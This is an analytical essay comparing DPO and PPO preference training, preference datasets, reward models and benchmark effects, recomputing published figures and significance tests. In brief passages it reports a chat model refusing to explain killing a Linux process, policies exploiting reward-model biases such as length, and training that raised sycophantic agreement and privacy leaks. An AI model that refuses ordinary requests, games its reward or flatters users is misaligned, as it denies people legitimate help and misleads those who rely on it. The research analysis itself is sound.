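The range favors data because it covers five datasets, while there are only two algorithms. The last column is fairer because it averages the gap over all ten pairs of datasets. It estimates what a developer would typically gain or lose by swapping one dataset for another, just as the first column does for swapping DPO for PPO.

By this measure, data has the larger effect in five of the six categories and about four times the effect of the algorithm overall, which supports the published ordering for this evaluation suite. The exception is coding, where the effect is 2.9 points for the algorithm and 2.2 for data. A suite with only the reasoning and coding categories would give 2.1 points for the algorithm and 1.9 for a typical change of data, a difference too small to rank them. A lab that tests a programming assistant on only those two categories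 would have no reason to prioritize data.

Neither the data nor the algorithm improves factuality much, though the study measures it only with MMLU. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training with these datasets mostly improves chat abilities and style and is less effective at teaching new facts. Adding more tests of factual recall to the suite would make both data and algorithm look less important, even with the same models.

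### Averages that depend on one dataset

The safety gain comes entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Over the other four datasets, PPO's average effect on safety is −0.2. The large data effect also comes from Chatbot Arena. Without it, the range of dataset means shrinks from 19.8 points to about 1.3. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO reduced the drop in safety from the SFT model's score of 91.8 but didn't prevent it.

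On this dataset too, PPO's lead over DPO comes from safety. PPO is 1.2 points ahead on the overall average but 0.9 points behind on average across the other five categories. The claim that PPO wins on all five datasets therefore depends on including safety in the average.

Nectar, a dataset with machine-made labels, similarly affects three other categories. With Nectar, PPO beats DPO by 5.4 points in reasoning and 6.6 in coding, but trails it by 8.0 in truthfulness. Leaving Nectar out cuts PPO's average gain over DPO from 1.3 to 0.3 in reasoning and from 2.9 to 2.0 in coding, and its average loss in truthfulness from 2.5 to 1.1.

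The Nectar result also casts doubt on the headline figure of 2.5 points for mathematics. The reasoning category is the average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. If PPO's gain on GSM8K never exceeded 2.5 points, its gain on BIG-Bench Hard with Nectar must have been at least 8.3. The 2.5 seems more likely to refer to UltraFeedback alone, like the 1.2 points that the abstract reports alongside it.

With Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the SFT model and lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised truthfulness by only 3.5 and coding by 0.5. PPO also did less harm than DPO with Chatbot Arena. One possible explanation is that the PPO models drifted less from the SFT model. If so, part of the apparent effect of the algorithm comes from how strongly each run penalized drift, which the researchers set separately for DPO and PPO. Measuring how far each of the ten models had drifted would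 test this explanation. The UltraFeedback results are evidence against it, because there PPO improved truthfulness by 2.2 points more than DPO did.

Across all five datasets, the DPO models averaged 1.6 points below the SFT model on coding, while the PPO models averaged 1.3 points above it. More than half of PPO's 2.9-point advantage over DPO therefore comes from avoiding DPO's losses. For a developer of a coding tool who might skip preference training altogether, PPO offers a gain of 1.3 points over the SFT model.

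PPO's higher reasoning scores may come from writing out intermediate steps. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step when given a mathematics problem, even without worked examples to copy. The PPO models could therefore score higher without having learned any more mathematics, though a user who wants correct answers benefits either way.

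A developer who has already chosen UltraFeedback can ignore most of these averages, because on that dataset PPO leads in every category except safety, where it is behind by 0.1. This is consistent with the study's recommended recipe of UltraFeedback, PPO and a large reward model. The average truthfulness loss of 2.5 points is a concern for developers using other data.

### One category, two opposite results

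PPO's average effect on instruction following is only 0.1 points, but it varies sharply between the tests in that category. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO models beat DPO models by an average of 3.4 points. The category score is a plain average of AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, so PPO models must have lost about 3 points in total on the other two. The researchers also report that PPO models tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, so the loss must have come from IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints, and it was probably at least 3 points.

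A study using only AlpacaEval 2 would find that the algorithm clearly improved instruction following, while one using only IFEval would find a decline. The category average suggests no change. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the PPO models still seemed "extremely yappy" despite their high scores on the length-controlled AlpacaEval. A talkative model could score well with AlpacaEval's judge and still break IFEval's word limits, though neither his remark nor the scores establish that this is why the IFEval score fell.

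### The same training on Llama 3

The 13-billion-parameter model is built on Llama 2. Ivison and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first on the same SFT data and then on UltraFeedback with DPO and PPO. In the table below, each PPO run uses a reward model of the same size as the model being trained.

| Category | Llama 2: DPO minus SFT | Llama 3: DPO minus SFT | Llama 2: PPO minus DPO | Llama 3: PPO minus DPO |
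|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +3.1 | −2.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Coding | +0.8 | −0.8 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Safety | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Truthfulness | +12.7 | +12.2 | +2.2 | −1.8 |
| Instruction following | +8.6 | +7.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Overall | +4.2 | +2.8 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

DPO improves truthfulness and instruction following by nearly the same amount on both models. In reasoning, it raises the Llama 2 model's score from 47.8 to 50.9 but lowers the Llama 3 model's from 58.6 to 56.2, a difference of 5.5 points between the two effects. The published GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions instead of the full 1,319. If so, the small GSM8K sample alone could give that difference a standard error of about 3.5 points. BIG-Bench Hard and variation between training runs would add to the error, so the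 difference could be due to chance. On Llama 3, PPO recovers only part of the loss, reaching 57.0, but it reaches 60.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

If the loss is real, its cause isn't clear. The two models differ in size as well as generation. The researchers also reused the Llama 2 hyperparameters for Llama 3, and these may have suited it less well. A stronger model may also have less to learn from UltraFeedback's reasoning answers.

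PPO's advantage over DPO also varies with the base model. On Llama 2, its largest gain is 2.2 points in truthfulness, but on Llama 3 it scores 1.8 points lower than DPO in truthfulness and 5.6 points higher in instruction following. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead of PPO on Llama 3, but this looks like a slip, since the overall scores are 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO.) Lambert reports in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO with other base models hadn't gone as well as with Llama 2.

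Which base model scores higher also depends on the test. *tulu v2.5 llama3 8b uf mean 8b uf rm*, the Allen Institute for AI's model card for the Llama 3 PPO model, lists 61.5 on GSM8K and 22.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The corresponding Llama 2 model scores 53.0 and 26.1. After the same preference training on the same data, the Llama 3 model scores 8.5 points higher in arithmetic and 3.4 points lower with the chat judge, although with 200 questions the arithmetic gap would have a standard error of about 5 points.

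### One run of each model

Ivison and colleagues trained each model only once because repeats would have cost too much, according to the checklist in the conference version of their paper. Their results therefore can't distinguish a lucky run of PPO on Nectar from an interaction between PPO and Nectar. When Li retrained models with DPO using different random seeds, the standard deviation of the GSM8K score was about 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion, though the larger figure comes from only two runs. If single scores in the ten-model experiment had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Most of the PPO effects on individual datasets are smaller than that, but the effects of 12.1 points in safety and 8.0 in truthfulness are much larger.

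The researchers call PPO's average advantage over DPO significant, with $p<0.05$ in a two-tailed paired t-test. They don't specify what they paired, and the answer matters. The natural choice is the two overall averages for each dataset, which gives five differences. The test statistic is then

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{5}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the five differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation. With the published overall averages, $t$ is 3.0 and $p$ is 0.04. Recomputing those averages from the six published category scores gives a $t$ of 2.7 and a $p$ of 0.053. Whether the result counts as significant thus depends on how the numbers are rounded. Pairing all 30 category scores instead gives a $p$ of about 0.28, so this is probably not the test that they ran.

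Even the favorable version of the test applies only to PPO's lead in the overall average, with this base model, recipe and evaluation suite. Weighting the suite differently would change the average for each of the five datasets. Without the safety category, for example, PPO's mean lead falls from 0.7 points to about 0.4, and PPO loses on one dataset.

### Later evidence on the ordering

Several later studies support the importance of data but don't test whether it matters more than the algorithm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, compared preference datasets while keeping the DPO training procedure fixed. A smaller, carefully selected mixture outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks.

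*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did change the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. It trained the 8-billion-parameter TÜLU 3 SFT model on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It used DPO and also SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model and corrects for answer length. SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points over the SFT model, about 1 point less than DPO did. Here too, useful data brought a much larger gain than the change of algorithm, but that gain is again measured against having no preference training.

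Studies also disagree about what makes preference data good. Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preferences, meaning how well the winner of each pair is chosen, matters more than the quality of the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on that of the rejected ones. Both findings could be true, because choosing winners more accurately will usually make the preferred answers better. But the first would lead a developer to spend money on more careful labeling, and the second on stronger models to write the answers.

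The most direct challenge to PPO's second place comes from an overlapping team. *Tulu 3* (2024) trained an early TÜLU 3 SFT model on UltraFeedback, the dataset on which PPO had previously led by 1.2 points. The model averaged 55.7 before this training, 55.2 after DPO, and 54.5 or 55.5 after PPO, depending on the KL coefficient. PPO no longer had a clear lead, and none of these runs improved on the starting model, even though UltraFeedback had been the best of the 14 datasets on TÜLU 2.

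Ordinary training settings had a much larger effect. The same researchers tried a length-normalized version of DPO, which adjusts for longer answers having lower probabilities. Its average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. Training for one pass through the data instead of three, with everything else the same, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. That 3.9-point gain is more than three times PPO's advantage in the earlier study.

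The learning rate, which controls how large each update to the model is, can even change which dataset looks better. *Tulu 3* trained a 70-billion-parameter model on two preference mixtures at several learning rates. The second mixture scored 3.2 points higher than the first at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, but 1.6 points lower at $5\times10^{-7}$. These are single scores too, but they suggest that comparing datasets at one learning rate may partly measure which one suits that rate.

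Later in the project, the team compared PPO and DPO again, using the same preference pairs and prompts for both. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. The researchers had not tuned the reward model and thought more work could improve PPO, but they chose DPO for most of their preference training. They kept PPO mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer.

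On such tasks the choice of algorithm can matter a lot. Li compared five algorithms on models with 1.5 billion parameters, and their GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points. The only wider range in the ten-model experiment is between the dataset means for safety. However, Li's preference pairs came from GSM8K's training problems, and the same five models scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH. He also didn't compare data sources, so his results don't show whether data or algorithm matters more, even on GSM8K.

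## Preference datasets that help on one test and hurt on another

The effect of data is easiest to see when the algorithm and starting model stay fixed. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same SFT model separately on each of 14 datasets. Only three datasets raised the model's scores in all five areas tested, which were reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Each of the other 11 lowered at least one score.

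The table below is calculated from their published scores. The first row has the SFT model's scores, and the other rows show how many points each dataset added or took away.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | −0.1 | −4.8 | +5.6 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
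| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | −1.0 | −5.5 | +10.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | +1.9 | +1.5 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −24.5 | +6.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | +2.6 | −7.4 | +0.1 | −33.7 | +6.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +9.0 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
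| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +3.7 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Model | 19,465 | +1.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +2.1 |
| Capybara | Model | 7,563 | −1.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Orca Pairs | Model | 12,859 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 0.0 | −1.9 | +11.6 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Model | 60,908 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +11.0 | +0.3 | +6.9 |
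| UltraFeedback, averaged aspects | Model | 60,908 | +3.1 | +0.8 | +12.7 | +0.1 | +8.6 |

The table leaves out factuality, where the 14 models scored between 54.7 and 55.7. Their scores ranged from 46.0 to 50.9 in reasoning and from 54.7 to 69.3 in truthfulness. A researcher who tested only factuality would conclude that the choice of dataset hardly matters. Each model was trained only once, so changes of a point or two mean little.

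Only HelpSteer and the two versions of UltraFeedback raised all five scores. The annotators of both datasets scored each answer on several aspects, such as helpfulness and correctness, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that this method produces better preference data. The two versions of UltraFeedback allow a cleaner test because they use the same answers and differ only in how they pick the winner. One uses GPT-4's overall score, and the other averages its scores for the separate aspects. Averaging raised reasoning by 2.1 points and truthfulness and instruction following by 1.7 each, but lowered coding by 0.6. These results favor scoring by aspect, but the differences are small enough that they could disappear in a second training run.

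### What a pair can teach

A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain why a dataset can improve one score and not another. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

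To see why, take any two answers $a$ and $b$. In the data, $a$ beats $b$ with frequency proportional to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency proportional to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the share of these comparisons that $a$ wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of each answer is then $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives the result above.

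An answer therefore becomes more likely if it is more common among the winners than among the losers. If correct arithmetic is equally common in both groups, training doesn't directly encourage it, however good the answers are. But training does encourage any incidental feature that is more common among the winners. Suppose 60 percent of winners and 40 percent of losers are long, and the answers are otherwise alike. The ratio in the formula is then 2.25 times as high for long answers as for short ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

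A preference dataset's effect on each test depends on which attributes its annotators saw and compared. In PRM800k, the preferred answer to each mathematics problem is correct and the rejected one is wrong. Training on it raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points, but the dataset came last in truthfulness and instruction following. HH-RLHF's annotators compared answers for harmlessness, and the dataset tied for first in safety but came last in reasoning. StackExchange has many programming questions, yet training on it lowered the coding score by 5.5 points. This is probably because its voters judged explanations written for people, while the coding tests check only whether a program runs correctly.

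### Toxic answers or fewer refusals

The 2023 Chatbot Arena data ranks third of the 14 datasets in instruction following but thirteenth in safety. HH-RLHF's labels also came from people, so human judgment alone can't be the cause of this gap.

The published safety score averages ToxiGen's measure of toxic text with XSTest's measure of refusals, so it can't confirm Ivison and colleagues' suspicion that the site's volunteers prefer toxic answers. The SFT model scored 91.8 for safety and 85.3 on XSTest, which implies that about 98 percent of its ToxiGen continuations were not toxic. If that share stayed the same after training on the 2023 data, a drop to about 36 on XSTest would produce the safety score of 67.3. Volunteers could cause such a drop by preferring answers over refusals, even if they didn't prefer toxic language. Separate scores for the two tests would show which explanation is right.

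### HH-RLHF and trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, studied HH-RLHF in more detail. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, all weak by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 pairs, then applied either PPO or DPO. They tested the models after each stage, so they could see which stage caused a change.

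Toxicity rose slightly after fine-tuning and fell again after PPO or DPO, so it ended almost unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the data, in which an automatic detector rated 5.7 percent of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6 percent of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO learn from the difference between the two groups.

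Stereotyping became much worse. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. The share of "yes" answers rose from less than 40 percent to more than 80 percent, mostly because of the fine-tuning stage. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF's helpful answers teach models to agree with users.

A habit of saying yes could also explain the study's one clear improvement. For the ethics test, the researchers described 983 morally wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality. On average, the share of incorrect "no" answers fell from 56.8 percent to 38.3 percent with PPO and 40.3 percent with DPO. Because every action was wrong, a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. The same change in behavior might therefore count as harm on one test and progress on the other. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether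 the models had become better at recognizing wrong ones.

In the privacy test, the researchers gave models a piece of personal information, told them to keep it secret and then asked for it. Leaks increased by 12 percent on average, mainly during PPO or DPO. The researchers think the helpfulness comparisons made models more likely to comply with the latest request, whatever it was.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 percent, whereas the HH-RLHF model in Ivison and colleagues' 14-dataset experiment gained 9.0 points. The first study had models choose from four or five options, while the second graded written answers. Most of the loss in the first study came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which the second doesn't measure because it starts from a finished SFT model. The two results may therefore be compatible, but a claim that HH-RLHF improves or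 reduces truthfulness means little unless it names the version of the test and the starting model.

### More pairs from the same source

To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut three of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The table shows how many points higher or lower DPO scored with the full dataset than with the reduced one.

| Dataset | Full size | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
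|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | −1.0 | −2.8 | +11.2 | +0.6 | −2.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | −1.6 | −0.6 | +5.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The extra StackExchange pairs raised the truthfulness score from 56.2 to 67.4 but lowered the coding and instruction-following scores. With Nectar, the extra pairs did not improve truthfulness but raised the coding score by 4.2 points.

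These comparisons vary the length of training as well as the number of examples, because every DPO run made three passes through its data. The model trained on the full StackExchange dataset trained for about eight times as long as the one trained on the reduced dataset, so its truthfulness gain may come from the longer training rather than from more varied examples. Training on the reduced dataset for eight times as many passes would help distinguish these explanations.

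Dataset size may account for much of the difference in truthfulness among the 14 datasets. The six largest, each with at least 60,908 pairs, have truthfulness scores from 62.2 to 69.3, and none of the smaller datasets scores above 60.3. Instruction-following scores show no such pattern. The 2023 Chatbot Arena data scores 50.8 with 20,465 pairs, while StackExchange scores 44.6 with 500,000.

The kind of data matters even when the datasets are the same size. With 60,908 pairs each, a model trained on the better version of UltraFeedback scored 13.1 points higher in truthfulness than one trained on StackExchange. Quality and quantity both affect truthfulness, so comparing public datasets at their original sizes can't show which one caused a gain.

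### Parts of UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback's prompts come from several older collections. Ivison and colleagues trained a separate model on the pairs from each of six sources.

| Prompt source | Pairs | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 45.5 |
| Evol Instruct | 10,000 | 55.5 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 |
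| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 45.4 |
| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 55.3 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 50.3 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 55.4 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |

They report that each source does best in at least one category, and they recommend a diverse set of prompts. Their scores support the first claim for five of the six sources. The exception is TruthfulQA, whose prompts produced the lowest truthfulness score even though they come from the benchmark itself. The TruthfulQA set has only 811 pairs, so the model may have had too little training to change much.

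The other sources' leads are weak evidence that each teaches a different skill. Some source has to come first in every category, and no lead is larger than 1.6 points. The sources also differ in size, and the largest one leads in truthfulness. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT, is more distinctive, with the highest score in instruction following and the lowest in safety. The Chatbot Arena datasets nearly showed the same pattern, but with a much larger drop in safety. GPT-4 labeled the ShareGPT pairs, so the pattern may come partly from the kinds of questions people ask chatbots, regardless of who judges the answers.

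The researchers also made three subsets of 10,000 pairs, using answers from strong, middling or weak models. The overall averages were similar, at 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, which the researchers take as evidence that the choice of winner matters more than the quality of the answers.

Much of UltraFeedback's lead over HelpSteer may come from its size. The full UltraFeedback dataset beats HelpSteer by 3.0 points on average, but HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs average 58.0, about the same as the best of the three UltraFeedback subsets. However, each subset excludes most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so a random sample of 10,000 pairs might do better.

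### Code pairs on two base models

*When Data is the Algorithm* extends the comparison to newer models and 14 benchmarks. It uses five datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, both already fine-tuned on the same example answers.

Code-Preference-Pairs, the only dataset devoted to programming, produced the clearest trade-off. The table lists its effect on five benchmarks, in points relative to the SFT model. ARC-C contains school science questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.

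| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.8 | +11.9 |
| ARC-C | −9.9 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag | −7.0 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.3 | +0.5 |

The coding gain is nearly the same on both models, but most of the damage appears only on Llama. A study that used only Llama would report that code data harms common sense, while one that used only Qwen would find little evidence of this harm. On Llama, the average over all 14 benchmarks rises by less than 0.1 points, which hides the trade-off.

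Llama's gain on TruthfulQA is hard to explain by the dataset's content, because annotators compared pairs of programs, while TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The same training made the model worse at picking the right answer on three other tests. The training may have changed how the model rates answer options in general, in a way that happens to help on TruthfulQA. A dataset's content is therefore only a rough guide to which tests it will affect.

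The differences are smaller in mathematics. A dataset called ORPO (also the name of a training algorithm) has the largest share of mathematics examples, at 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for the larger TuluDPO. On both base models, ORPO has the best GSM8K score and TuluDPO has the best MATH score. The gaps are between 0.5 and 2.5 points, so they could be noise, but the order is the same on both models. The paper attributes TuluDPO's strength in mathematics to its larger number of examples, which may be true for MATH but not for GSM8K, where ORPO scores higher.

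Labeling errors may weaken all these effects. In four of the datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the labeled winner in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs, though it agreed more often on code. Some of the disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes, but wrong labels make winners and losers look more alike, which leaves DPO less to learn from.

### Better winners or worse losers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of answers directly. It collected five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to rank them from best to worst, and trained the TÜLU 3 SFT model on different pairings. Each score is the average of three training runs, which makes the results more reliable than most in this field.

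Their main conclusion, that the preferred answers matter most, depends on the benchmark. The table shows this with figures calculated from their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The second column gives the range of scores when the preferred answers vary and the rejected answer is always the worst. The third gives the range when the rejected answers vary and the preferred answer is always the best. The last two give the SFT model's gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers and its gain from DPO on pairs of the best and worst.

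| Benchmark | Range, preferred answers vary | Range, rejected answers vary | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 2.9 | +23.1 | +23.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 3.6 | +10.3 | +15.4 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| IFEval | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.2 | +3.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.8 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

In this experiment, the preferred answers matter nearly four times as much as the rejected ones on AlpacaEval 2, but the two matter equally on GSM8K. The difference isn't surprising, because the reward model that ranked the answers had learned to predict preferences, which is roughly what AlpacaEval's judge measures. The answers it ranked higher were more likely to please a judge, but they didn't necessarily contain better arithmetic.

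The last two columns help show whether the rejected answers are needed at all. Imitating the best answers produces almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about two-thirds of it on TruthfulQA, but only DPO improves scores on IFEval and MMLU. A researcher who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 could reasonably decide to skip preference training and just fine-tune on good answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. All seven pairings raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, by 2.5 to 8.2 points, and lowered the IFEval score, by 1.6 to 7.8. UltraFeedback raised both scores. Chance is unlikely to explain the opposite effects of Open Assistant 2, because they appeared in every pairing.

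Mixing in answers from the model being trained can also raise some benchmark scores and lower others. When such answers made up 10 percent of a high-quality UltraFeedback mixture, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 4.9 points and GSM8K by 1.4, but TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. With lower-quality preferred answers, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.9 points and TruthfulQA barely changed.

### Choosing pairs from 200 answers

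Developers who generate their own preference data can sample many answers to a prompt, but then have to choose two to pair. They usually pair the answer with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this choice by sampling 200 answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. They picked answers at seven points in the reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of the mean. Seven points give 21 kinds of pair, and training four models on each kind produced 84 trained models.

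Rejecting the answer that scored at $\mu-2\sigma$, instead of the worst one, raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.1 to 48.1 percent. The preferred answer was always the highest-scoring one. The other three models improved by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The researchers suspect that the most extreme pairs lead to overfitting.

The rejected answer can matter far more here than in the previous experiment. When it was at $\mu+2\sigma$, close to the preferred answer, the Llama model's win rate was 25.9 percent, barely above the 23.8 percent before training. The formula for DPO's best policy predicts this, because there is little to learn when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. The quality of the rejected answer seems to matter little only when it is clearly worse than the preferred one.

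Xiao and colleagues tested all 84 models only on AlpacaEval 2, so the comparison shows which pairs lead to the highest scores from that benchmark's judge. The order might differ for mathematics or truthfulness. They tested their final recipe more widely. It keeps the worst of five answers as the rejected one and takes the preferred answer from a growing number of samples. With 400 samples, it scored 37.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.5 for the usual choice of the best and worst answers.

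On other tests, the extra samples made little difference. Going from five samples to 200 changed the GSM8K score from 76.9 to 77.3 and the TruthfulQA score from 40.6 to 39.7, both differences within the noise. The researchers accurately describe this as no loss of performance, but a developer who cares mainly about arithmetic would see no measurable benefit from generating 40 times as many answers.

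## Reward models and training prompts

With PPO, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores, not directly from the preference pairs. A reward model that agrees with more of the preference labels sometimes produces a worse policy, and the best choice of reward model depends on the test. Many developers still choose by agreement with the labels, expecting it to lead to a better policy.

### Objective mismatch

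Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict how its environment behaves and uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions, because a few errors in critical places can do more harm than many errors elsewhere.

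Preference training has three objectives that can diverge. Developers train the reward model to match the labels on a fixed set of pairs, train the policy to score highly with the reward model, and then judge the policy on benchmarks that neither step used. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers too readily assume progress on one objective means progress on the others, for example when they treat a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. One symptom they cite is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, as if the question were about killing a living thing. They did not test their argument with an experiment, so their paper doesn't show how weak the links between the objectives are.

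Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a simple model to relate a reward model's accuracy to the results of training. Suppose the reward model's score $r$ is the true quality $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. Then

$$a=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma},\qquad d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}=\cos^2(\pi a)$$

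Here $a$ is the reward model's accuracy, the chance that it puts two random answers in the right order, and $d$ is the expected gain in true quality for each point of reward gained. Wen and colleagues solved their equations numerically, but the equations simplify to this form. According to Lambert and Calandra, reward models usually agree with at most 60 to 75 percent of the labels on new pairs. If those labels were always right, true quality would rise by about a tenth of any gain in reward at 60 percent accuracy, and by half at 75 percent.

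In this model, higher reward always brings some real improvement, and accuracy determines how much. But a reward model's errors are rarely independent of what the policy does. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy can make every answer long, and the error no longer averages out. Another reward model with the same accuracy might make scattered mistakes that no policy could exploit. Accuracy also ignores the size of mistakes because it measures only whether answers are ranked in the right order, while PPO trains on the scores themselves.

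Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to very different results under heavy optimization. *R-Align* (2026) gives an example with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of only producing a score. Both performed about equally well on the standard reward-model benchmarks. When each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other.

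### Size, data and prompts in eight models

Ivison and colleagues tested reward models and policy training prompts together in a factorial ablation. They trained four reward models, one for each combination of two sizes and two datasets, and ran PPO with each on two sets of prompts.

The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters. Their training data was either UltraFeedback or a mixture of 259,851 pairs that added StackExchange, HH-RLHF, Nectar, HelpSteer and PRM800k. The prompts came either from UltraFeedback alone or from a mixed set of the same size, which the researchers drew at random from UltraFeedback's prompts plus 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts. These are the published scores:

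| Reward model | Prompts | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | Mixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 13B, mixture | Mixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | Mixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
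| 70B, mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B, mixture | Mixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

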